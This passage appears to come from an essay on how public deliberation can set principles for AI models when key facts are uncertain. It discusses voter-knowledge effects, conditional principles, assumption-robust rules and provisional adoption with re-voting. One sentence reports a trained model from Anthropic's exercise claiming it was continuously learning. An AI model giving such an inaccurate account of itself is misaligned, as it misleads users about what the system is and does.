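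President Gerald Ford once tried to eat a tamale without removing its husk. One scholar suggested that Mexican American voters could use such a blunder to judge how well he understood them, but Bartels, in *How smart is the American voter?*, saw no evidence that this shortcut was reliable. People who judge a chatbot's accuracy by its confident tone may be using a similarly poor shortcut.

Althaus (1998, *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*) applied the same idea to policy questions from American surveys in 1988 and 1992. He found that low and uneven knowledge can considerably distort measures of public opinion. The public looked more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others than it would have if everyone had been equally well informed. Knowledgeable people also gave opinions more often, and they tended to be richer, older, white and male. If the same is true of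 questions about AI, counting only people who feel able to answer would favour some groups over others.

The main objection to these estimates is that informed people differ from others in more than knowledge. Someone who works for an AI company probably knows more about chatbots than most people of the same age and income, but also has a financial interest in looser rules. The estimated effect of knowledge would include the effect of that interest. Researchers can add occupation to the model, but they can't measure some other differences, such as how much people liked technology before they learned about chatbots.

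Meta and Stanford could calculate such an estimate for their 2023 forum, which recorded both quiz answers and opinions. But quiz scores were still low after the forum, so the estimate might depend on the few participants who answered every question correctly. Briefing a random half of participants on a single fact would give stronger evidence, but only about that fact.

Enlightened preferences could also help expose spurious unanimity. If some users and some advisers knew how accurate the stated confidence was, they would vote differently from each other, and the model would predict a split. It could not predict this split if nobody yet knew how accurate the stated confidence was.

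### Four ways to choose principles anyway

Developers have to give a model some instructions before all the facts are known. They can deal with this in four ways, each with drawbacks.

Organisers could ask about values and beliefs separately. They could ask people whether they would want the AI to state its confidence if it was usually right, whether they would want this if it was usually wrong, and which they think is more likely. The answers would reveal the conflict between users and advisers. Pivato and Tchouante support this separation in principle, because what society should believe is a question of knowledge, what it should value is a question of ethics, and there is no reason to expect one method to answer both.

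Asking separate questions takes more time. Anthropic's participants cast about 38 votes each, which would cover only 12 principles at three questions per principle. What people want may also influence what they believe, so their answers to separate questions may not be independent. Someone still has to supply the belief that organisers use, and Chain of Alignment gave that job to experts.

People could vote on conditional principles, such as "if tests show that its stated confidence is accurate, the AI should state it". Users would support this and advisers would oppose it, without either group changing its prediction. In OpenAI's survey, participants could have voted to allow erotica only once the company had shown that its model reliably left out abusive material. This condition would have delayed the feature without anyone having to predict the problems that OpenAI later found in testing.

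Somebody has to choose the test, set the pass mark and report the result, and a company that wants to release a feature shouldn't do all three alone. The number of possible situations also grows quickly. Three uncertain yes-or-no facts produce eight, and few participants would want to vote on a separate rule for each.

Principles that are acceptable under many factual assumptions are preferable. The Collective Dialogues policy on medical advice required the AI always to state that it can make mistakes. This warning is useful whether a chatbot gets one answer in five wrong or one in fifty, so people who disagree about its accuracy can support the requirement for the same reason. Support for a rule against answering medical questions at all depends much more on the error rate.

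This approach favours cautious and rather bland principles, because it rejects a rule that would do a lot of good if one disputed assumption were true. The result also depends on which assumptions organisers consider, and if they include far-fetched ones, hardly any principle will pass. Even a warning that chatbots make mistakes could do harm if chatbots became so accurate that the warning mainly discouraged people from following good advice.

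**Adopting a principle provisionally and asking people again** comes closest to Mansbridge's ideal, because they can see some of the consequences before they vote a second time. Participants in Anthropic's exercise could have read the trained model's claim that it was continuously learning, then reworded the principle that seems to have encouraged it. The Collective Dialogues policies already included a clause requiring updates.

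Asking again costs money, and some participants won't return. People may also get used to a rule and stop noticing what it prevents. The approach is unsuitable when a mistake could do serious harm before the next vote, for example if an AI helped someone make a weapon. For less dangerous rules, organisers could give a provisional principle an expiry date to reduce the risk that it becomes permanent. Without an expiry date, a company that likes the first result has little reason to hold another vote.
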